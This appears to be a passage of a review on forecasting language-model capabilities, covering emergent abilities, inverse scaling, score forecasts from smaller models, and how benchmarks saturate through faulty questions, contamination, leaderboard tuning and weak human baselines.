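This curve stays near zero and then climbs steeply, although nothing sudden happens in the model. The climb begins at larger sizes for longer answers. Schaeffer and colleagues use the formula as an approximation, acknowledging that a model's mistakes are not independent. For example, a model that forgets to carry a one in addition may get two digits wrong.

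A short test makes the effect look stronger. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and so appear to lack the skill completely.

The researchers tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, scores for four- and five-digit answers jumped. When they instead counted the digit changes needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on perfect answers. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. However, only four model sizes support the claim of a smooth curve, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

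They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, whose tasks used 39 preferred scoring rules. Two of these rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. This supports their explanation, but less strongly than it seems to, because both rules are natural choices for questions with a single right answer. The kind of question might therefore matter as well as the rule.

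Finally, the team produced jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained image networks of several designs and deliberately scored them with all-or-nothing rules, which made abilities seem to emerge. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but it leaves open whether scoring rules created all the jumps in language models.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where a correct answer is a single letter rather than a long chain of tokens.

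### Why a smooth measure is not yet a forecast

Even if partial credit turns every jump into a smooth curve, people usually need to know when a model will give right answers, as Wei argued in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). The sum 100 + 278 illustrates Koyejo's case for partial credit, since 376 is a much better answer than −9.34. But both are wrong, so a bookkeeper could not use either.

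Converting the smooth measure back into a score also magnifies small errors. Suppose a developer expects a larger model to get each token right 99% of the time on answers of 100 tokens. The formula gives a score of 37%. If the true figure is 98%, the score will be 13%, more than 20 points below the forecast, and if it is 99.5%, the score will be 61%. The general scaling law does not help much, because it predicts the average loss over all text and the developer needs the loss on this one task.

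Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, noted in the Quanta article that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict when a score will jump or which measures will show it. In that sense, Li said, the abilities are still unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues had explained jumps that researchers had already seen, which is easier than predicting the next one. Their method also applies only to tasks that someone has thought of, so it does not help with skills that nobody has tried.

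Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at Anthropic, made a different objection in the same article. He said some jumps remain even when the answer takes one step or the measure is continuous. If so, scoring rules cannot account for all the jumps.

### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues looked for the kind of jumps Tamkin described. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and later tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on different amounts of text.

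Models with the same loss got about the same scores, even when one was small and trained on a lot of text and the other was larger and trained on less. On eight benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise.

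The researchers then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, but the Brier score improved earlier. This score adds up the squared errors of a model's probabilities for all the options in a question, and lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make jumps disappear in LaMDA's results.

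Du and colleagues argue that an early improvement in the Brier score need not mean that a model knows more. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores

$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

A model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 100% gets a Brier score of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. It can halve that average to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Before the loss reached the threshold, the models in the experiment never did better than 0.75.

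This is good evidence that some skills have a real starting point, but weaker evidence for sudden leaps, because scores rose gradually once the models had passed the threshold. It also does not make the starting point predictable. A developer who knows the threshold can use the scaling law to calculate how large a model must be to reach it, but finding the threshold requires a model that has already passed it. Other developers also cannot reuse the figure of 2.2, because loss depends on the text and on how a program splits it into tokens.

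Equal loss means equal skill only under the conditions of the experiment, in which all the models were trained on the same text and had nearly the same design. Du and colleagues also note that fine-tuning on instructions can improve scores on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K.

Chance may also affect whether a model acquires a skill. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, notes that models trained identically except for their random starting values can split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The average over many such models may then rise smoothly with size even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. A company that can afford only one large training run gets only one of these possible results. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found discontinuous changes using continuous measures, as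 Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended. Its models were small, so it does not settle whether the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM were of the same kind.

Both sides agree that loss falls smoothly, that large models can do things small ones cannot, and that all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates some jumps. They disagree about how many jumps remain with better measures, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of the jumps as contested in October 2026. The disagreement is of limited importance to forecasters because a series of scores near zero gives them no trend to extend, whether the model is improving undetected or has not started to learn.

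### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some tasks show a visible trend in which models get worse as they grow. In 2022 and 2023, a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $100,000 for examples of such tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 entries. The organizers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute varied by a factor of about 100,000. Some of the models were private, so contestants could not tailor their tasks to them. Eleven entries won the lowest prize of $5,000, and none met the standard for a higher one.

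People found the winning tasks easy, agreeing with the official answers at least 98% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues identified four likely causes of the models' failures:

- **Strong habits from training.** In one task, the model must copy a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often. GPT-4 failed on an example of this task too.
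- **Imitation of human errors.** A model is told that if P is true then Q is true, and that Q is false. It must conclude that P is false, an inference that people often get wrong in the text it learned from.
- **An easier task that looks like the real one.** When the contestants added "not" to ordinary quiz questions, models could answer the original question and ignore the negation.
- **Misleading examples.** The model must judge whether a bet was a good one from its odds. In all the solved examples, the good bets happened to win and the bad ones to lose. In the final question the outcome goes against the odds.

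The contest scored models by the probability they assigned to the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these declines. The contestants were searching for failures, so the number of winners does not measure how common the problem is.

When Google researchers later tested PaLM on the winning tasks, performance on several of them fell with size at first and then rose again in the largest models, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. The third cause suggests how this could happen. A small model can do neither task and guesses, a medium one does the easy task, and a large one does the intended task. The opposite pattern appeared in a task where the model is told to ignore any instructions that appear later in the text. Models got better at this as they grew, up to a point, and then got worse.

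These reversals are a more serious problem for forecasters than flat scores. Forecasters can see that a flat series has no trend to extend, but they would probably have trusted a clear downward trend across several model sizes and, on some of these tasks, predicted the wrong direction.

### Forecasting scores from smaller models

The best-known success at predicting a score is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the company extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the average negative logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself, because the former fell along an approximate power law, much as loss does. The forecast was close to the result for most of the problems.

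The method requires every small model to solve each problem at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI could measure very low pass rates by having its small models try a problem many times, but it still left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast. OpenAI therefore predicted improvement in a skill that the small models already had to some degree. The forecast is impressive, since GPT-4 was among the strongest models in the world, but it does not cover the case that people worry about most, in which small models never succeed.

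Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty to forecasting. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced it by following individual questions through each step of the scoring, using five families of open models and 12 benchmarks.

To score a multiple-choice question, a program starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. It then rescales the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 100%. Finally, it gives credit if the correct option has the highest probability. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the starting probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the final step reduced the correlations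 further.

Predicting a model's multiple-choice score takes more than knowing how much probability the right answer will gain, because the score also depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% will choose it if the other 60% is split equally among three wrong answers, but not if the whole 60% goes to one of them. As models grew, the wrong answers often gained probability too, perhaps because larger models are better at recognizing what a plausible answer looks like. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

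Averaging over many questions does not remove this problem, because shifting probability from one wrong option to another may change the result on one question but not on the next. The Brier score has the same problem, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The three researchers who had used that score in 2023 to smooth out jumps were among those who reached this conclusion a year later. The two results are compatible, because a curve can look smooth and still be hard to predict. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

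In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, to see how often test scores follow a simple curve. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

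The 39% figure may overstate how many tasks researchers could have forecast, because it counts tasks on which a curve fits existing results. Predicting the score of a model that has not yet been trained is harder. However, some of the other tasks also improved with scale, though less regularly, so a rough forecast might still have been useful.

Small differences in method also changed the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first group's results but rose cleanly in the second's. The groups had designed their models differently and offered different numbers of answer options. On another test, one collection of training text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but worse when they measured it on code. A scaling law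 for test scores is therefore much less likely than one for loss to hold when the experimental setup changes. The second group's models had at most 1 billion parameters, however, and Lourie and colleagues suggest that better methods may yet make such forecasts routine.

### Proxy measures and hints

Researchers made several such attempts in 2026. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula for the curve. The network learns how scores tend to develop from the histories of many open models, then predicts a model's future accuracy from its past scores and its loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

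Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for signs of a skill in models that cannot yet use it. They give the model an expert's solution to a problem and record how well it predicts each token. A model that cannot solve the problem may still predict the expert's steps well. They defined 80 such measures, including some based on whether the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses and some that give extra weight to rare words.

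They tested the measures on OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model whose developers published copies saved throughout training. Using copies from the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted the scores at 1.4 million steps, which took about 18 times as much compute to reach. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The MMLU forecast was within 0.1 points of the actual score.

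The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one it missed by 6.9 points while the forecast based on compute was almost exact. No single measure worked best on every benchmark, so the researchers chose one for each from its early results. They also predicted the later scores of one model, which is easier than predicting the scores of a larger model that does not exist yet.

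*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) studied the case that OpenAI's HumanEval forecast had left out, in which small models score almost nothing. The researchers made the test easier by giving models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. In another version, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped choose each token. With enough help, even weak models got some answers right, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints grew.

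The researchers found that hints and compute are roughly interchangeable. In simplified form, their law is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where *C* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, *H* is the amount of help and *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If *β*₂ were twice *β*₁, one full unit of help would raise the score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers fit the law to small models at every level of help, then set *H* to zero to predict how a large model will do without any.

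Their main test used Delphi, a series of open models built for scaling research. Without hints, the Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, until they reached about 10²² operations of training compute. The hinted law, fitted to models with no more than 10²⁰ operations, predicted the score of a model with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the researchers added models with up to 10²² operations.

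The ordinary method can also greatly overestimate scores. From the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 12%, and the forecast made with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and tests in the main comparison, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

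This is the best evidence so far that a score near zero can contain a usable signal, and it supports the view that small models often make progress that ordinary scoring hides. It does not yet show that developers can foresee new skills in general. The main comparison left out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so it is unclear how often the method would predict a rise that does not happen. Chance differences between training runs also had a large effect on the predictions. The average error for Delphi was 3.3 points with several runs at most levels of compute, but 10.2 with only the original run at each level. The method also requires problems that someone has already written and solved, because the hints come from worked solutions.

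Most of these forecasting results come from models that are small by current standards. Delphi was the only family in the hints study whose models all shared one training recipe, and its largest model used about a third of GPT-3's training compute and a twenty-fifth of PaLM's. OpenAI did forecast a leading model's performance on HumanEval, but only on problems that much smaller models could sometimes solve.

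## How long benchmarks last: surveys of many tests

To extend a trend in test scores, a forecaster needs results from several models on the same test, with room left for higher scores. Models passed the human baselines of GLUE and SuperGLUE within two years of each test's release. Two large surveys give an idea of how often tests last such a short time, although both rely on incomplete records.

### Steady growth, plateaus and bursts

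*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks, 2,447 in computer vision and 1,318 in language. The results come from a July 2022 copy of Papers With Code, a website that gathered published benchmark scores.

The benchmarks use hundreds of different measures, and most have no reliable floor or ceiling. The researchers therefore compared each new record with the total gain on that benchmark:

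$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

*R*ᵢ is the new record, *R*ᵢ₋₁ the previous one, *A* the first result and *M* the latest record. Suppose the best score goes from 50% to 60%, then to 85% and 90%. The total gain is 40 points, so the three steps make up 25%, 62.5% and 12.5% of it. The method makes very different measures comparable, but it treats the latest record as the top of the scale whether that record is 99% or 40%. A flat curve may therefore mean that models have reached the limit of the test, or only the limit of current methods.

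Ott and colleagues then used a neural network to group the curves by shape. They included only curves with at least five records over at least a year. Some benchmarks have more than one measure, so there were 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks.

| Pattern | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

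Extrapolation fails to predict bursts because the earlier scores give no sign of them. For example, a line through the best MATH scores before Minerva would have stayed near 7%. Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons for a flat curve: methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling. Only a ceiling rules out a later jump, but the curve looks the same in all three cases. The improvement may also come from another field. Researchers borrowed a network design from computer vision to classify text, and later used the Transformer, which was designed for language, on images. Nobody could have predicted either advance from a single benchmark's past scores.

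The analysis included only benchmarks with at least five record scores. This excluded benchmarks on which nobody made progress, so the 22% is not the chance that stalled scores will suddenly rise. It also excluded tests that one or two models exhausted immediately, which have the shortest lives.

The records have large gaps. Only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. To see how much was missing, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read 365 of these papers, and 14 contained a record score, which implies about 291 such papers in all. Papers With Code listed 95, about a third of that estimate. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to just over half.

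Missing results can create false bursts. If a score climbs from 50% to 90% in four equal steps and the website lacks the three scores in between, the curve shows a single 40-point jump. Earlier research found that most of the missing papers had few citations, which limits the error, but the number of bursts remains uncertain.

### Measuring saturation

In 2026, Akhtar and colleagues proposed a numerical rule for deciding when a benchmark has stopped being useful, which Ott and colleagues had not done. They applied it to 60 text benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are near the ceiling and too close to tell apart statistically. If the scores are that close but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better method could separate the models again. The definition doesn't include human performance, because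 two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

Their saturation index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The standard error, *SE*, is the typical size of chance variation in the gap between two models, so *R* measures the gap in units of that variation. If the five models tie, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high saturation.

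When calculating the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of the number of questions, rather than by the number itself as in the usual formula, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. If the best model scores 96% and the fifth best 92%, the gap is 4 points. On a test with 164 questions, the length of HumanEval, the square root is 12.8 and the standard error is 9.4 points. This gives an *R* of 0.43 and an index of 0.83, which counts as high saturation. On a test with 10,000 questions, the standard error is 3.3 points, *R* is 1.20 and the index is 0.24.

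The square root is a compromise, and it strongly affects the results. With the usual formula, the index for the 164-question test would be 0.10 instead of 0.83. Akhtar and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into five saturation categories, and only 18% stayed in the same category when they tried the usual formula. Most of the others moved to a neighboring category, and the order of the benchmarks changed little, so the ranking is more reliable than any count of saturated benchmarks.

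The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the ceiling. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, the index was even higher, at 0.99, although the best models scored only about 79% and a better model could still have gained about 20 points.

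### Age, size and safeguards

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included age, number of questions, popularity and several design choices. Age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors. Older tests tended to be more saturated, and tests with more questions less so.

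The effect of test size comes partly from the index's formula, since more questions reduce the standard error and so lower the index for the same gap. Larger tests do make small differences easier to detect, but the statistical model is not independent evidence of that.

Age alone had only a weak effect on saturation, and it was not statistically significant. About 43% of the benchmarks from the previous two years were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The sample excluded old tests without up-to-date results, which may have hidden part of the effect. The figure for new tests matters more to a forecaster, because it shows how many stopped separating the best models within two years.

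Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that open-ended answers or hidden test questions kept a benchmark useful for longer. The comparison of answer formats is reasonably fair, since the two groups are similar in size (31 open-ended benchmarks and 28 closed ones, such as multiple-choice tests) and in age. But only four benchmarks had hidden questions, too few to rule out a large benefit from hiding them. Even if hiding the questions cut the true saturation rate from 50% to 25%, there would be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or more saturated benchmarks among four.

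The researchers also concluded that expert curation makes a benchmark more resistant to saturation, but the evidence is thin. Benchmarks written by crowdworkers were more often saturated, but they were also older. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-curated tests resisted saturation better at comparable ages, and they point to ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which still separated the leading models when they collected their data. But they also class MATH-500 as expert-curated, and it was among the most saturated.

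Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination. These 40 were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 21 months older on average, so researchers had had more time to improve scores on them and to find their faults.

### Why the best scores stop rising

Scores may level off because models have mastered the skill, but confirming this requires a test with correct answers. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) observed that scores often plateau at 90% to 95%, after which researchers attribute the remaining errors to bad questions and move to a harder test. To check whether bad questions were to blame, the team sampled questions from 15 older benchmarks and inspected each one that at least one leading model had missed.

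About 5% of GSM8K's problems were faulty. One begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". On most of the 15 benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But the models also failed some sound questions. In one, someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. On most of the corrected tests, no model available in January 2025 got every question right, so scores that levelled off near 95% had hidden mistakes on easy questions as well as faults in the tests.

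Wrong answer keys can also keep scores below 95%. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty. A model that answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score 93.5%.

Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions. Ten leading models scored 55% to 60% on the full set, but 86% to 93% on the 43 sound questions. Ranked on the sound questions alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first, though a single answer separated first place from fifth. In formal logic and professional law, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorized the official answers, although a model can also give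 the official answer without memorizing it if the question is merely unclear.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that correcting labels in two standard image benchmarks did not change the ranking of the models. By contrast, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of 103 vision models, found that 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images with suspect labels.

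Faults can also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in GSM8K and in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into later benchmarks that reused their questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use statistics to flag questions with unusual patterns of answers, such as questions that weak models get right more often than strong ones. Across nine benchmarks, experts who reviewed the flagged questions found up to 84% of them faulty.

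Even when a question is sound, a grader can fail to recognize a correct answer, as GenEval's object detector did with newer pictures. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes the same problem in physics, where a grading program may reject a formula equivalent to the official one. After experts regraded the answers, the leading physics benchmarks proved to be nearly saturated.

Contamination raises scores toward the ceiling without a matching gain in skill. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for 13 consecutive words shared with a test, so it could not catch reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for examples that teach a model how to solve a particular test question. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set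 of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test. The method used for GPT-3 would have removed about 6% of the Codeforces matches and 0.1% of the MBPP matches. Some overlap is unavoidable because MBPP includes common programming tasks, such as flattening a nested list.

To measure how much such examples help, the researchers then trained three small models on 10,000 examples each, including 500 rewritten questions based on half of MuSR, a reasoning test. On the other half of MuSR, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the rewritten questions. They improved little or not at all on a related test, so most of what they learned seems specific to MuSR, although one of them was close to guessing on the related test. In programming, however, training on rewritten MBPP problems raised a model's HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, so practice on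 one benchmark can also teach a more general skill. Spiesberger and colleagues think that contamination explains part of the progress on benchmarks but that some of it is real.

The leading models may depend less than others on having seen a benchmark's problems in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced new problems modeled on GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on these than on GSM8K, but the leading models showed little or no drop.

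Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions, by trying many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish one score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead over another on the Arena's scale is expected to win about 64% of votes between them. The highest of ten noisy scores is usually a lucky one, so a developer can raise its published score this way even if all ten versions are about equally good.

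A test may also be too short. If two models' true success rates are 96% and 95%, a test needs about 3,300 questions before a one-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points. Comparing the models question by question can reduce the number needed, because both answer the same hard questions, but this doesn't help if both models get everything right.

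### Scores above the human baseline

Researchers often treat a benchmark as solved once a model passes its human baseline. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues looked at where these baselines came from. They focused on SuperGLUE, where the best systems beat people on six of ten tasks.

On seven of the ten tasks, people had answered only part of the test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 of the 3,245 questions. A sample that small makes the score uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, which is more than the best system's lead of 3.4 points.

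Low pay may also have affected the results. The people who set the baseline for one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, MultiRC, people had an error rate of 18% when judging whether proposed answers were right, partly because of flaws in the answer key. For one question, the key lists "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. A model trained on many examples from the same source can learn such quirks, but a careful reader can't guess them.

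At a conference in Copenhagen, the researchers gave 25 participants six questions from Word in Context, the SuperGLUE task on word meanings. On three of the six, most participants gave an answer that would be scored as wrong. For example, 17 thought that "fall" means different things in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but the official answer is that the meanings are the same. Six questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

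Later benchmarks often provide little information about their human scores. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks that combine pictures and text. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those mentioned a time limit for the people who took the test.

Nobody had run a fair comparison between people and the systems, so Declerck and colleagues do not claim that people were still better. Models quickly passed the GLUE and SuperGLUE baselines. This is good evidence that the tests soon lost their value, but weak evidence about when models came to understand text as well as people do.

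### Connecting an old test to a new one

When researchers replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one, they break the series of scores that forecasters rely on. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to link MMLU scores to MMLU-Pro scores using six models tested on both. If each point gained on MMLU went with one point on MMLU-Pro, a line through the results would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.31 with ordinary percentages but 0.98 on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A forecaster's estimate of progress on MMLU-Pro would therefore depend on the scale, and six models are too few to settle which scale to use.

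Costa estimated that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 models scored on both tests, if their scores were as spread out as those of the six models. That spread is hard to get once the old test is saturated, because the newest models all score nearly the same on it.

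## Tests designed to stay difficult

A test can outlast several generations of models only if most of it is too hard for the current one, but questions that every model fails cannot show which model is better. A rough calculation shows how tight this constraint is. Suppose scores follow the same kind of S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used in their capability index. The gap between a model's capability *C* and a test's difficulty *D* then equals a logarithm called the log-odds:

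$$C - D = \ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

The log-odds are −2.2 at a score of 10% and +2.2 at 90%, so a model must gain 4.4 units of capability to go from one to the other. If the best models start at 10% and gain 2 units a year, the test stops being difficult for them after about 2.2 years.

A test would need questions spread over 20 units of difficulty to last ten years at that pace of 2 units a year. If the questions were spread evenly, starting at the level of today's best model, that model would score below 10% on about nine-tenths of them. The test's makers would have to write every question at the start and wait years to learn whether the hardest ones were any good. The pace is only an illustration, and progress on real benchmarks has been both faster and slower.

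### New questions for every new model

One way to keep a test difficult is to keep writing new questions. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, noted that models used to take decades to catch up with people on popular benchmarks but now took a few years. Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *Dynatask*, estimated that older tests such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs) took several years to saturate, while newer language tests took about a year.

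Dynabench, a website run by Facebook AI Research with several universities, replaced the fixed test with a cycle. People write examples that the best current model gets wrong, and others check that the model was wrong. Researchers then train a better model, partly on the new examples, and the writers try to fool that one.

The method exposed weaknesses that ordinary tests had missed. Leading models scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but no higher than 50% on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, a set of similar problems that people had written to fool models. In Dynabench's hate speech task, 44% of the 41,255 examples fooled the model.

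The cost per question rises as models improve. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers fooled the model in less than one in ten attempts. An example cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary datasets. Kiela and colleagues hoped the tests would last long enough to justify the expense.

A changing test also makes progress harder to track, because scores from different rounds cannot be compared directly. Kiela and colleagues replied that machine-translation contests already change their texts from year to year, and advised researchers to keep testing models on the earlier rounds. They could not fully answer another objection, that a question written to fool one model may be easy for a model of a different design.

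By 2022 Dynabench had 24 tasks and more than 559,000 examples, according to Thrush and colleagues. The makers of two later tests, Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam, also tried candidate questions on current models and kept those that the models failed, but they then left the set unchanged instead of repeating the process.

### A large collection and its hardest part

BIG-bench, which Google researchers and hundreds of outside contributors presented in June 2022, relied on variety. Its 204 tasks ranged from chess problems to guessing a film from a row of emoji, and the organizers focused on tasks they believed models of the time could not do. That belief was already out of date for some tasks, since Google had reported two months earlier that PaLM's overall score on 58 of them was higher than the average human rater's.

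In October 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues picked 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater, and named the set BIG-Bench Hard. They then tried chain-of-thought prompting on existing models. PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the tasks, and a version of Codex did so on 17.

The earlier results had come from prompts that called for an immediate answer, so the researchers had selected tasks that were hard to do without writing out intermediate steps. Many of these tasks became much easier once the models could write out those steps. Test makers who choose questions that current models fail cannot tell in advance which failures come from the model and which from how people use it. The average rater was also a modest standard, since the best raters did much better.

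By 2025 leading models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks, and researchers at Google DeepMind replaced each task with a harder one in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The original collection was no longer regularly used by then. Akhtar and colleagues left it out of their survey of 60 benchmarks because they could not find recent enough scores for it.

### Questions for experts

Test makers also turned to specialists. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held or were studying for doctorates. Other experts in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. GPT-4 scored 39%. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 beat a group of experts on 198 of the questions.

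FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems that can take a research mathematician hours or days. The best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's o3 model scored 25.2% in December 2024, but outsiders had reason to treat that score with caution because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from specialists in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026), the organizers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. At the launch in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%. Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

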